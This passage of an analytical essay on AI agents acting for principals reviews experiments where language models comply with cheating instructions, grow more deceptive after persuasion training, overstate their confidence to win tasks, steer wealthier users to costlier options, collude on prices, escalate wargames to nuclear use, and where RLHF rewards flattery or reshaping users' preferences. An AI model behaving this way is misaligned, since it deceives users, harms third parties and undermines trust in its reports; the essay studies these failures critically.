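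That limit is too high. The score counts missed gains as losses, so it differs from the money Alice receives. On average she gets 0.67 by herself and 1.90 through Bob, a difference of 1.23. A fee of 1.40 would satisfy the rule but leave her with 0.50, less than she would have made alone. The qualitative conclusion still holds, because Bob is worth using at any fee below 1.23. Even an agent that tried to minimise Alice's payoff would be worth using if its worst option were better for her than her own best one.

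Reach can also make delegation worse, since an agent may face situations that its principal never would have. Other agents' responses can create these situations. Ashby made its cheap and unreliable offer only because the purchasing agent was doing the buying, so a manufacturer that judged the agent by its choices among the old quotes would have missed the resulting loss.

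## Experiments with AI acting for people in games and markets

Delegation theory takes an agent's objective as given and derives its consequences. Experiments can show which objectives people give to machines, and how current models behave when they pursue those objectives among people or other models. To isolate the effect of the objective, an experiment must keep everything else the same, including the system's abilities, its information and the other players.

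### Reporting dice through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave 597 people in the United States a task that rewards lying. Each participant saw ten die rolls on a screen, reported them, and earned one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, for which honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

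One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

- **Rules.** Participants specified which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- **Examples.** They chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program on. The reports were honest in one set, sometimes inflated in another and always six in the last.
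- **A goal.** They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants | Honest if they had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| By the participants themselves | 95% | – |
| By a program that followed rules | 75% | under 0.01% |
| By a program trained on examples | 50% | 33% |
| By a program with a goal | 15% | 14% |

The shares were very similar in a repeat with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate.

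The last column shows a weakness in the comparison. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so participants who moved the dial one notch counted as cheats, and the group was about as honest as a dial set at random. Köbis and colleagues also analysed the size of the reported numbers, and their main findings held, so the counting method doesn't fully explain the effect. But the three methods differ in more than how loosely they state the objective.

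The program did roughly what people asked of it, so the cheating began with the instructions. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people find it morally harder to ask for cheating explicitly. Writing a rule to report every 1 as a 6 means spelling out a lie, whereas people who turned a dial towards profit could ask for more money without deciding how much lying they would accept. When people reported for themselves, nearly all of them stayed honest, although lying would have earned them more. A loosely stated objective can therefore omit something that the principal would have insisted on in a detailed instruction.

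Participants may instead have wanted the extra cents all along and avoided an explicit lie only out of embarrassment. In that case, the dial matched their preferences better than the rules did. To decide between the two readings, the researchers would have needed each participant's considered ranking of the outcomes, including how the money was earned. They asked about moral emotions afterwards but found no clear interpretation of the answers.

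### Agents that refuse

In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, and 975 others acted as the human agents. The writers asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, by their own account, and asked for no more of it from machines than from humans.

The agents' behaviour differed much more than the instructions they received. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by complying. The language models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die-roll task and about 60% in a task where people declared income and paid a 35% tax to the Red Cross. The four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, so newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's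 instruction reduced cheating the most. A general reminder about fairness had little effect on most of the models.

The human agents behaved like the worker who walks around the vase, because they applied norms that their instructions left out. But when the principal wanted to cheat, the obedient machine served that principal better than the honest human did. Behaviour can therefore match the principal's preferences and still be bad for others, such as the Red Cross, which bore the cost of the cheating in the tax task.

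These experiments compare different kinds of agent and different ways of instructing them. They involve no strategic response, since the dice don't react and nobody audits the taxes. The basic effect also occurs with human agents. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who had to divide money through human agents tended to choose those who gave away the least. The paper itself found that delegation can also make people more generous to their group. In a collective-risk dilemma, selfishness endangers the player's own money too, which may explain part of the difference from the die-roll task.

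### Training for customers, votes and attention

In the die-roll task, people chose an objective for a program that had no skill at persuasion. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience, then checked what else the training had changed. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: advertising electronics, campaigning for political candidates, and writing social media posts about news articles.

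For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two competing messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 people with different personalities, who each commented on the messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the first model on the message that most of them picked. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback, with the trained model competing against its untrained version.

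| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
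| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it gave a bombing's death toll as 80, when the reported toll was at least 78. The models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou checked five kinds of harm under both training methods, and harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were both for Llama's disinformation on social media.

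The increases look larger in the paper's abstract, which reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. With the method that gained Llama 6.3 percentage points in sales contests, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

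Each model competes with its own earlier version, so the comparison partly isolates the effect of the objective, but training also changes a model in other ways. With the simpler method, Qwen won only 50.1% of its sales contests, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Such a small gain with customers can hardly explain the extra misrepresentation. Training a model on randomly picked messages would show how much of the increase comes from training on its own output.

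Another group could have trained only on winning messages that agreed with the product description. This would be closer to the preferences of a seller who wants customers but doesn't want to deceive them. If that group won nearly as many contests with less misrepresentation, the problem would be what the original objective left out.

The audience in these experiments also never learned from experience, whereas real customers can return a case that isn't silicone and distrust the seller's next advertisement. El and Zou did test one trained model with people, who preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that the training made the advertisements more persuasive, but it doesn't show that sellers would be better off after customers had used the products.

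### A self-interested and a moral agent set prices

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) compared two objectives more directly in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They trained one copy of GPT-4o on the choices that *homo economicus*, who maximises their own payoff, would make in simple economic games, and another on the choices of *homo moralis*, who also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

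The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull give the moral type this utility function:

(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the player's payoff from action x when the other player chooses y, and κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the moral question. The last term is the payoff if both players choose x.

Lu and colleagues then let the agents set prices in a repeated game between two firms, using prompts that encouraged either collusion or competition. They compared the results with the Nash equilibrium price for a single round.

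| Agent | Prompt that encourages collusion | Prompt that encourages competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Close to the monopoly price | Slightly above the Nash price |
| Self-interested | Moderately above the Nash price | At the Nash price |
| Moral | Above the Nash price, but the lowest of the three | Well below the Nash price |

This comparison isolates the effect of the objective better than most of the other experiments. Both trained agents started from the same model and went through the same kind of training, so they differ mainly because of their utility functions. But the prompts also changed prices a great deal, and a prompt is part of the stated objective too.

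The moral agent's low prices are surprising because, if "everyone" means the two firms, the formula favours high prices. Both firms earn more when both charge more. In the earlier example with demand of 4 − p₁ + p₂, two agents with κ = 0.5 would charge 8 above cost, while two self-interested agents would charge 4 above cost. The trained agent may have learned a wider idea of doing the right thing that includes customers, or it may have applied the formula badly outside the games it was trained on. In both cases, the utility function used in training did not reliably predict what the agent would do in a new game.

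Neither function came from asking an actual owner. An owner who cared only about profit would reject the moral agent's low prices, while one who also cared about customers might accept them. The experiment compares two stated objectives, so it can't show how well either would satisfy an owner's full preferences.

### Pricing algorithms that learn high prices

A pricing algorithm can also harm customers when its objective is exactly what its owner wants. In the same example, each firm earns 32 per round if both charge 8 above cost. A firm that cuts its price to 6 above cost earns 36 in that round, but if its rival responds and both prices fall to 4 above cost, it earns only 16 in each later round. An algorithm that learns this pattern will keep its price high, even if nobody tells it to collude. Lu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fish and colleagues, who found that language models may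 collude tacitly in this way.

Köbis and colleagues describe a rental-market algorithm, advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", that engaged in unlawful price fixing. If the landlords wanted higher rents and didn't mind how they got them, the objective left out nothing they cared about, even though it harmed tenants. Such cases are an argument for competition law, but they support P1 only if the landlords also wanted to stay within the law and the objective failed to reflect that.

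### Dilemmas scored by everyone's welfare

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 invented scenarios about subjects such as military escalation and medical malpractice. They used GPT-5.1 to turn risks from a public database into six kinds of two-player game. In 61% of cases, the models chose the action that was best for the two players combined.

| Game | The difficulty | Socially best action chosen |
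|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 47% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to agree, but on different options | 47% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperation is best for both, but risky if the other backs out | 57% |
| Chicken | Both lose badly if neither gives way | 77% |
| Coordination | Both need to choose the same option | 80% |
| No Conflict | None | 100% |

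Many of the failures counted in the 39% figure served the person the model was advising, so the figure does not measure misalignment alone. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister asks whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their development. The minister's ranking of the outcomes makes speeding up the better choice whatever the rival does. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended speeding up, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting limits. This gives both countries a better result if the rival's minister gets the same advice, but leads to the first minister's worst outcome if the rival speeds up. Across all the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the socially best action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%.

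The Prisoner's Dilemma accounts for over two-fifths of all the failures. These failures illustrate the earlier result that principals can do badly even when each has a faithful agent. The Stag Hunt failures have a different cause. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to any other outcome in that game, and a player backs out only if it doubts the other will cooperate. Better beliefs about the other player or a way to make promises would therefore help more than a better objective.

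The benchmark varies the game and the model but never the objective, so it doesn't isolate the objective's effect. Cobben and colleagues found that changes to the rules could improve the results by up to 31%, with a mediator helping the most. A direct test of the objective would keep the minister's scenario unchanged and tell one copy of a model to maximise national advantage. Another copy would be told everything the minister cares about, including the risk of accidental war.

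### Simulated players who dislike losses

Human preferences may lead to different behaviour even when both players face the same payoffs. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated this with agents that maximise expected utility, standing for AI systems, and agents based on prospect theory, standing for people. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people evaluate gains and losses from a reference point r:

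v(x) = (x − r)^0.88 if x is at least r

v(x) = −2.25 · (r − x)^0.88 if x is below r

The factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. The theory also gives too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. With the typical values that Waldner and colleagues quote, an agent that could lose 10 on a coin toss would accept the bet only if it could win about 27. An agent that maximises expected money would accept if it could win anything above 10.

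Waldner and colleagues ran different pairs of these agents through repeated two-player games. The results ranged from barely distinguishable behaviour to known effects of prospect theory, and some were unexpected. Earlier theory that they cite partly explains this range. If the reference point is the outcome a player expects in equilibrium, loss aversion can considerably change the equilibria in which players randomise, but not those in which nobody does.

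The simulations vary the preference function in a controlled way, but the "human" is also a machine with a stated objective, defined by a formula that fits people's choices better. It also isn't clear which function should measure success. Turning down the coin toss is right for people who endorse their dislike of losses, but if they regard that dislike as a mistake, the prospect-theory agent is acting against their considered preferences. Waldner and colleagues present the model as an early framework for comparison and don't claim that it predicts how people and AI will interact.

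### Nuclear crises between language models

In some experiments, language models play the leaders of nuclear powers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the early ones. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and that most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer models.

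*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) ran 21 longer games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each of the 329 turns, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Deadlines greatly changed the results. Claude won all its games without a deadline but 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Each of these win rates comes from eight or fewer games.

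Reports differ on how often the models used nuclear weapons. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* says they used tactical weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in about 75% of games. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, give 95% for the same study.

League and Dawson's own wargame comes closest to isolating the effect of the objective. Two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute, and AI players ran both sides. When the players set their own agendas, they avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. When they gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

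They suggest that escalation may come from the game's objectives rather than from a warlike tendency that models pick up from their training texts. But they ran each version only a few times and say they can't separate the explanations. Unlike Payne's game, theirs also let players describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The jump between their second and third versions is still suggestive, because that change was to Red's goals.

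A nuclear war caused by Red's instruction would be the kind of failure P1 describes only if Red's leaders wanted to avoid such a war more than they wanted the territory. The instruction didn't mention this preference, and a player could reasonably have inferred either that Red's leaders held it or that the game was about winning.

Other details of a simulation can affect the result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and a strike in the final round wins without retaliation. The rest of its title, *Try Asking It in Japanese*, indicates that the advice depends on the language of the question, even though the language changes neither the payoffs nor the goal. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, notes that language models in open-ended wargames often choose the moves and also decide their outcomes. Matlin considers such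 games useful for exposing failures but not for showing that a system is safe.

### What the missing comparison would look like

None of these experiments compares a system that has a stated objective with the same system acting on its principal's full preferences. League and Dawson's game could be extended to do so. Before play, people in the role of Red's leaders would rank the possible endings, for example:

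1. a settlement on Red's terms
2. the border as it is
3. a settlement on Blue's terms
4. any use of nuclear weapons

One copy of the model would receive only the instruction to resolve the dispute on Red's terms, and a second would receive the leaders' whole ranking. A third would receive the short instruction and a general remark about nuclear war, to check whether mentioning the subject alone makes a model more careful. The researchers would judge every game by the leaders' ranking.

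The experiment would also test P4 by having each copy play against both a Blue that follows a fixed script and one that responds. If Blue's responses make a faulty objective worse, the short instruction should fall further behind the full ranking when Blue responds. Blue would also need to know Red's objective in only some games, because a reckless objective can win concessions from an opponent who knows about it.

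A few studies contain parts of this design. *Even More Deception* (2026) had the same models play the party game Werewolf with the objective of helping their own team, staying alive, or helping the other side. It ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective. The study varies the objective in a strategic setting, but it tests selfishness and sabotage rather than a well-meant instruction that leaves something out.

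*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) separated a model's incentives from its knowledge. The model reported how confident it was that it could complete a task, then earned a fee if the user gave it the task. The researchers told it the true chance of success, so it couldn't be overconfident by mistake. It still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it knew it would probably fail. In the paper's model of delegation, this destroys 68% of what users and the agent could gain. Most of that loss is permanent, because even a user who recognises the exaggeration can't recover the information an honest report would have contained.

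*Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) comes closest to testing AI that acts on a person's full preferences. In 4,500 runs, five AI models chose working hours for a user. When the instructions asked them to serve the user faithfully, they picked the user's best option every time. When given conflicting objectives, Claude mostly still did so, while other models moved the user's income up or down. But the models were shown a score for the user's welfare next to each option. When they had only a formula for the score, they agreed with it much less, and when they had only the underlying facts, they hardly agreed with it at all. The models told to serve the user faithfully were therefore also following a stated objective, which happened to be correct. The experiment also wasn't a game, since nobody responded to the choice of hours.

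Replacing the score with more information about the user would not be enough. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models access to invented users' profiles and emails and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. In about 325,000 trials, eight models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users who made the same request. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost wealthier users $198 more on average. A wealthy traveller may well want a better seat, so this alone doesn't prove the models acted against anyone's preferences. But some models took wealth into account even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. One model found three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket to a user who wanted the most affordable fare, although a $91 ticket was available.

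## Whether behaviour driven by human preferences is more robust

If P5 is right, behaviour driven by preferences would prove more robust in the missing experiment. The prediction needs testing separately for people acting for themselves, machines that maximise the true utility function and machines that act on inferred preferences, because each has different weaknesses.

### Why people might hold up better

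Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on research in psychology and economics to describe four layers of preference that people have at the same time: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. These layers often conflict, so one can restrain another. A purchasing manager who wants to save money and go home early may still turn down Corran's cheap quote because she sees herself as someone who keeps the assembly line running.

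Norms and sanctions restrain people from outside, as they do the worker who walks around the vase. Most of the human agents in the die-roll experiments likewise refused to cheat to the maximum, even though doing so would have paid them more.

People also search less thoroughly than machines can. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon, who found that people tend to "satisfice", meaning they accept an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. They often have to, because many decisions are too complex for anyone to work out the best option exactly.

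### How much of the advantage is weaker optimisation

The three original suppliers show how much difference limited search can make. Ashby, Birch and Corran charge €10, €9 and €7 per part, but with delays included their average total costs are €10.40, €10 and €15. The table gives the average total cost per part if a buyer asks one, two or all three of them for a quote, picking them at random.

| Quotes collected | Buyer who minimises price | Buyer who minimises total cost |
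|---|---|---|
| 1 | €11.80 | €11.80 |
| 2 | €13.33 | €10.13 |
| 3 | €15.00 | €10.00 |

More search helps a buyer if their objective is right, but otherwise makes the outcome worse. Even a buyer who cares only about price and stops after one quote does better than an agent that searches thoroughly for the lowest price.

A purchasing manager who minimises total cost but collects only two quotes does better by €4.87 per part than a machine that minimises price and collects all three. Limiting the machine to two quotes would remove €1.67 of that difference, or about a third. The rest comes from the manager's concern about delays and her knowledge of how often each supplier is late.

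The proportions depend on these invented figures, but the method applies generally. A fair test of P5 has to give the person and the machine the same amount of search. Otherwise, a benefit of searching less may be mistaken for a benefit of human preferences. Designers could also get this benefit by stopping the machine early, and people can lose it when high stakes make them search harder.

### People who work to a target

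In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell described a social version of Goodhart's law. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt both the indicator and the process it is supposed to monitor.

The public school district in Atlanta, Georgia, set targets for test scores. In 2011 investigators appointed by the state's governor reported cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. Teachers had erased pupils' wrong answers and filled in the right ones. The report named 178 teachers and principals, 82 of whom confessed. The investigators blamed the cheating on targets that were often unrealistic and a culture of fear, intimidation and retaliation.

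The teachers knew what tests were for, and cheating put their careers at risk, but this was not enough to protect the pupils. Sanctions can also discourage good behaviour, as when employees fear retaliation for reporting a colleague.

But the case is only partly evidence against P5. The teachers acted on their own preferences, which included keeping their jobs, while the district, as the principal, relied on a stated objective. The scandal therefore counts against the idea that a human agent will reliably make up for a bad target, but it doesn't show that a person pursuing their own aims, without a target set by someone else, would fail in the same way.

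### Framing, timing and preference reversals

People acting for themselves have different weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran describe Kahneman and Tversky's classic finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the probabilities are identical. A supplier could exploit this by advertising "95% on time" instead of "5% late", but a price-minimising agent would ignore the wording.

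People's expressed preferences can also change depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. In one well-known example, people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the unlikely one.

Preferences can also reverse as time passes. Suppose someone values any money received after today at 80% of its face value. Offered €100 in 30 days or €110 in 31 days, they value the options at €80 and €88 and plan to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, although only the date has changed, they take the €100, because it is now available immediately and they value it in full, while they still value the €110 at €88.

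These findings are a problem for the benchmark as well as for P5. If a person's ranking depends on how or when they are asked, it isn't obvious which ranking is the true one. An all-things-considered judgement may settle many cases, since few people would insist that a 5% death rate is worse than a 95% survival rate. It is less clear that the patient plan should always overrule the impatient choice.

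### A three-step money pump

A person's preferences are sometimes circular. Suppose the purchasing manager compares suppliers two at a time. If their prices differ by €1 or less, she takes the more punctual one, and otherwise the cheaper one. Ashby charges €10 and is late 2% of the time, Birch charges €9 and is late 5% of the time, and a new supplier, Dunmore, charges €8 and is late 10% of the time. Her rule is sensible enough for any single comparison, but it ranks Ashby above Birch, Birch above Dunmore and Dunmore above Ashby.

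If she will pay €100 to exchange a contract for one she prefers, a broker can take advantage of her:

1. She has a contract with Dunmore and pays €100 to exchange it for one with Birch, which is more punctual.
2. She pays €100 to exchange Birch for Ashby, which is more punctual still.
3. She pays €100 to exchange Ashby for Dunmore, which is €2 cheaper.

She now has the contract she started with and €300 less. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function can represent her preferences, because Dunmore's number would have to be both lower and higher than Ashby's. An agent that minimises price can't be exploited this way, because a ranking by price can't be circular. On this point, the crude stated objective is more robust than the manager's richer preferences.

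In practice, the broker would first have to discover the manager's rule, and she would probably notice the trick after one round. A money pump shows that preferences can be exploited, but not that anyone loses much money this way. Framing effects are the more practical worry, because exploiting them takes only a change of wording.

### A machine that maximises the true utility function

This machine's score matches the preference by definition, so its objective has no errors for a wider search to find. In the table of quotes, it corresponds to the buyer who minimises total cost and does better with every additional quote.

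Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite proof that many utility functions are too hard to maximise exactly in a reasonable time, so in practice the machine might have to approximate. Searching over rough estimates of utility would bring back the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

Perfect alignment also does not solve the problems between agents. Two faithful machines can still both defect, as in the game with payoffs of 99 and 1. A rival may also treat a faithful machine worse than one committed to a different objective, as in the duopoly. P5 is therefore true of the ideal machine when it acts alone, but not in every game.

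### How inferred preferences become a stated objective

Engineers who want a machine to act on preferences have to infer them from evidence. The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to give each response a score s, usually on the assumption that the probability of a person preferring response i to response j is

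p(i ≻ j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

In the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring response an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. When developers then train the language model to get high scores, the reward model becomes a stated objective, and the overoptimisation scaling laws apply.

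Errors in a reward model are hard to notice. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when asking which of two poems is better. Developers therefore cannot check whether a reward model has overrated a poem in the way they can check an answer in mathematics.

Choices alone don't determine preferences. In the formula for noisy choice, exp(β · EU(c)), reversing the sign of both β (the person's reliability) and the utilities leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The same choices therefore fit both a person who usually picks what they like and a person with the opposite tastes who usually picks what they dislike. Everyone rejects the second interpretation because of what they already assume about people, not because of the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention,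 so that a machine can treat a hurried decision as weak evidence of what someone wants.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that the people who compare responses to produce preference data usually judge how helpful or truthful a response is, not which one they prefer all things considered. Pooling many people's answers then loses information about how strongly each person prefers one response to another. They cite a proof that the usual method amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule based on the order in which each voter ranks the options. If 60 out of 100 people slightly prefer a joke that deeply hurts the other 40, the joke gets the higher score.

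### Strong preferences and small errors

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, examine how errors in a preference model spread from one comparison to another. Take three options i, j and k. In the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons of i with k and of k with j determine the comparison of i with j:

p(i ≻ j) = 1 / (1 + [(1 − p(i ≻ k)) · (1 − p(k ≻ j))] / [p(i ≻ k) · p(k ≻ j)])

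Suppose people prefer i to k 99% of the time and k to j only 2% of the time, so both i and j nearly always beat k. The model has to infer which of the two is better without any direct comparison. The table shows the effect of a small training error in the first probability.

| Learned probability that i beats k | Implied probability that i beats j |
|---|---|
| 98.01% | 50% |
| 99% (correct) | 67% |
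| 99.99% | 99.5% |

Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for the last case, but their formula gives 0.995. Either way, an error of one percentage point turns a moderate preference into a toss-up or a near certainty. This happens because small differences between probabilities near 100% correspond to large differences in odds. For example, odds of 99 to 1 are a probability of 99%, and odds about a hundred times as high, 9,999 to 1, are a probability of 99.99%.

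How often this matters depends on the data. If all combinations of the two known probabilities were equally common, the result implies that an error would grow more than tenfold in only about 0.3% of cases and more than twofold in about 7%. But strong preferences are probably common on safety questions, where nearly everyone rejects the same responses. Developers can remove the problem for any pair by asking people to compare i with j directly, though they can't do this for every pair.

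Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether a trained language model is equally sensitive. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat a second in 99% of their comparisons, and the researchers varied how often the second beat the third. No example compared the first with the third. The model's learned preferences sometimes jumped from nearly 0% to nearly 100% after a fairly small change in the data. Not all of these jumps occurred where the theory predicts, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the general worry than for the exact formula.

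One proposal is to ask people to rank three or more options at a time, which makes the model less sensitive but costs more. Developers could also weaken the strongest preferences in the data. This is awkward because a preference that nearly everyone shares may be one the system most needs to respect.

### Preferences that the system can change

So far, the inferred preferences have been assumed to be fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Russell, whose critique of the standard model started the argument, is a co-author.

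In their main example, an AI system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and would rate the first exposure at −100. But it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would then rate each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, the total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into someone he didn't want to become.

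Using Bob's preferences from a different time doesn't solve the problem:

| Whose judgement counts | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Change him, if it plans far enough ahead |
| Bob's at the start | Hold him to his first views, even if he would later reject them |
| Bob's at the end | Change him straight away, since only the changed Bob will judge |
| Every version of Bob he could become | Nothing, because the versions disagree |

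Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. They consider ordinary RLHF similar to the third row, because people judge a response after it may already have swayed them. Training can then reward a model for flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

Planning only for the short term doesn't reliably help either. Clickbait gets an immediate click but loses the user's trust later, and a system with a short horizon doesn't account for that loss. A system that plans further ahead will avoid clickbait but has more time to change what its users want.

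This is a serious objection to P5 because some crude objectives don't have this weakness. An agent that minimises the price of a part gains nothing by changing the manufacturer's tastes, since the price doesn't depend on them. But an agent scored on the manufacturer's satisfaction can raise its score either by finding better parts or by persuading the manufacturer to accept worse ones.

The result still allows for good influence, such as that of a teacher or therapist, who is supposed to change people. Carroll and colleagues note that humans generally manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of when change is legitimate, and hope that AI systems can do the same. Their mathematics shows only that there is no easy way to tell good influence from bad, because the same numbers could describe a harmful obsession or a taste for classical music that someone is glad to have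 acquired.

### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment in general. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, health or beauty. A record that someone chose Birch over Corran doesn't include the reason, and without it a machine can't tell what that person would choose in a new situation. Preferences also change, depend on other people and are sometimes unacceptable, as when an angry user wants to hurt someone.

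They propose that a system should instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good purchasing agent, for example, would keep to its budget, honour contracts and refuse to deceive suppliers. A good general assistant would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and respect the interests of others. It would still learn each user's preferences, but its role would determine how it used them. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that philosophers also increasingly question whether a machine that follows preferences is therefore following values.

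A defender of preferences can reply that an all-things-considered judgement already includes reasons, values and norms, so if the manufacturer's considered ranking puts honest dealing above a small saving, a separate standard adds nothing. This reply works for deciding whether an outcome was good for the manufacturer, but less well for teaching a machine, which has to generalise from a limited sample of choices. Relying on the manufacturer's preferences also doesn't protect suppliers if it really does prefer to cheat them.

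A more practical difficulty is conveying the standards to the machine. If designers write them down, the written standards will have gaps, as contracts do. If people judge how well responses meet the standards and a reward model learns from those judgements, training can exploit that model's score too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that RLHF already works largely this way, since its judges apply standards such as helpfulness. Their proposal could give the machine a better target, but it doesn't remove the weakness P3 describes.

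They also accept that learning a reward function is appropriate for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how they weigh cost against quality. The purchasing agent's job is similar. Their objection is strongest for an assistant that helps with every part of someone's life. Such a system might steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy, because they bring more reward. They suggest a possible remedy: a machine that ranks the ways of carrying out a given series of tasks but has no preference between different series. It would then have no reason to influence which tasks it gets.

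### Whether competition forces machines to maximise utility

A machine with incomplete or circular human preferences doesn't maximise a single utility function, and a familiar argument holds that such machines won't last. According to this argument, others can exploit anyone who violates the conditions for expected utility, and competition will remove machines that can be exploited. If so, a capable machine that starts with such preferences would have to revise them to fit one utility function, and designers would again have to worry about a maximiser.

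Harris summarises this argument in three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and knowing that a system maximises expected utility makes its behaviour predictable. The philosopher Adam Bales considers all three false.

Against the first claim, he notes that companies compete fiercely but often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose one director ranks the suppliers Ashby, then Birch, then Dunmore, another ranks them Birch, Dunmore, Ashby, and a third ranks them Dunmore, Ashby, Birch. A majority then prefers Ashby to Birch, Birch to Dunmore and Dunmore to Ashby, so its preferences are circular, like those of the manager with the money pump. Avoiding every possible trap of this kind takes a great deal of computation, and most of the traps will never occur.

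The second claim fails for continuity, the condition that a good enough chance of a better outcome can outweigh a small risk of a worse one. A factory that refuses any risk of a fatal accident violates continuity. It may pay a lot for small reductions in risk, but nobody can lead it through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss. *Absolutist AI* (2023) adds that training need not gradually remove such a refusal. If the system is penalised for taking too great a risk of killing someone, whatever else it would gain, then taking that risk never raises its reward.

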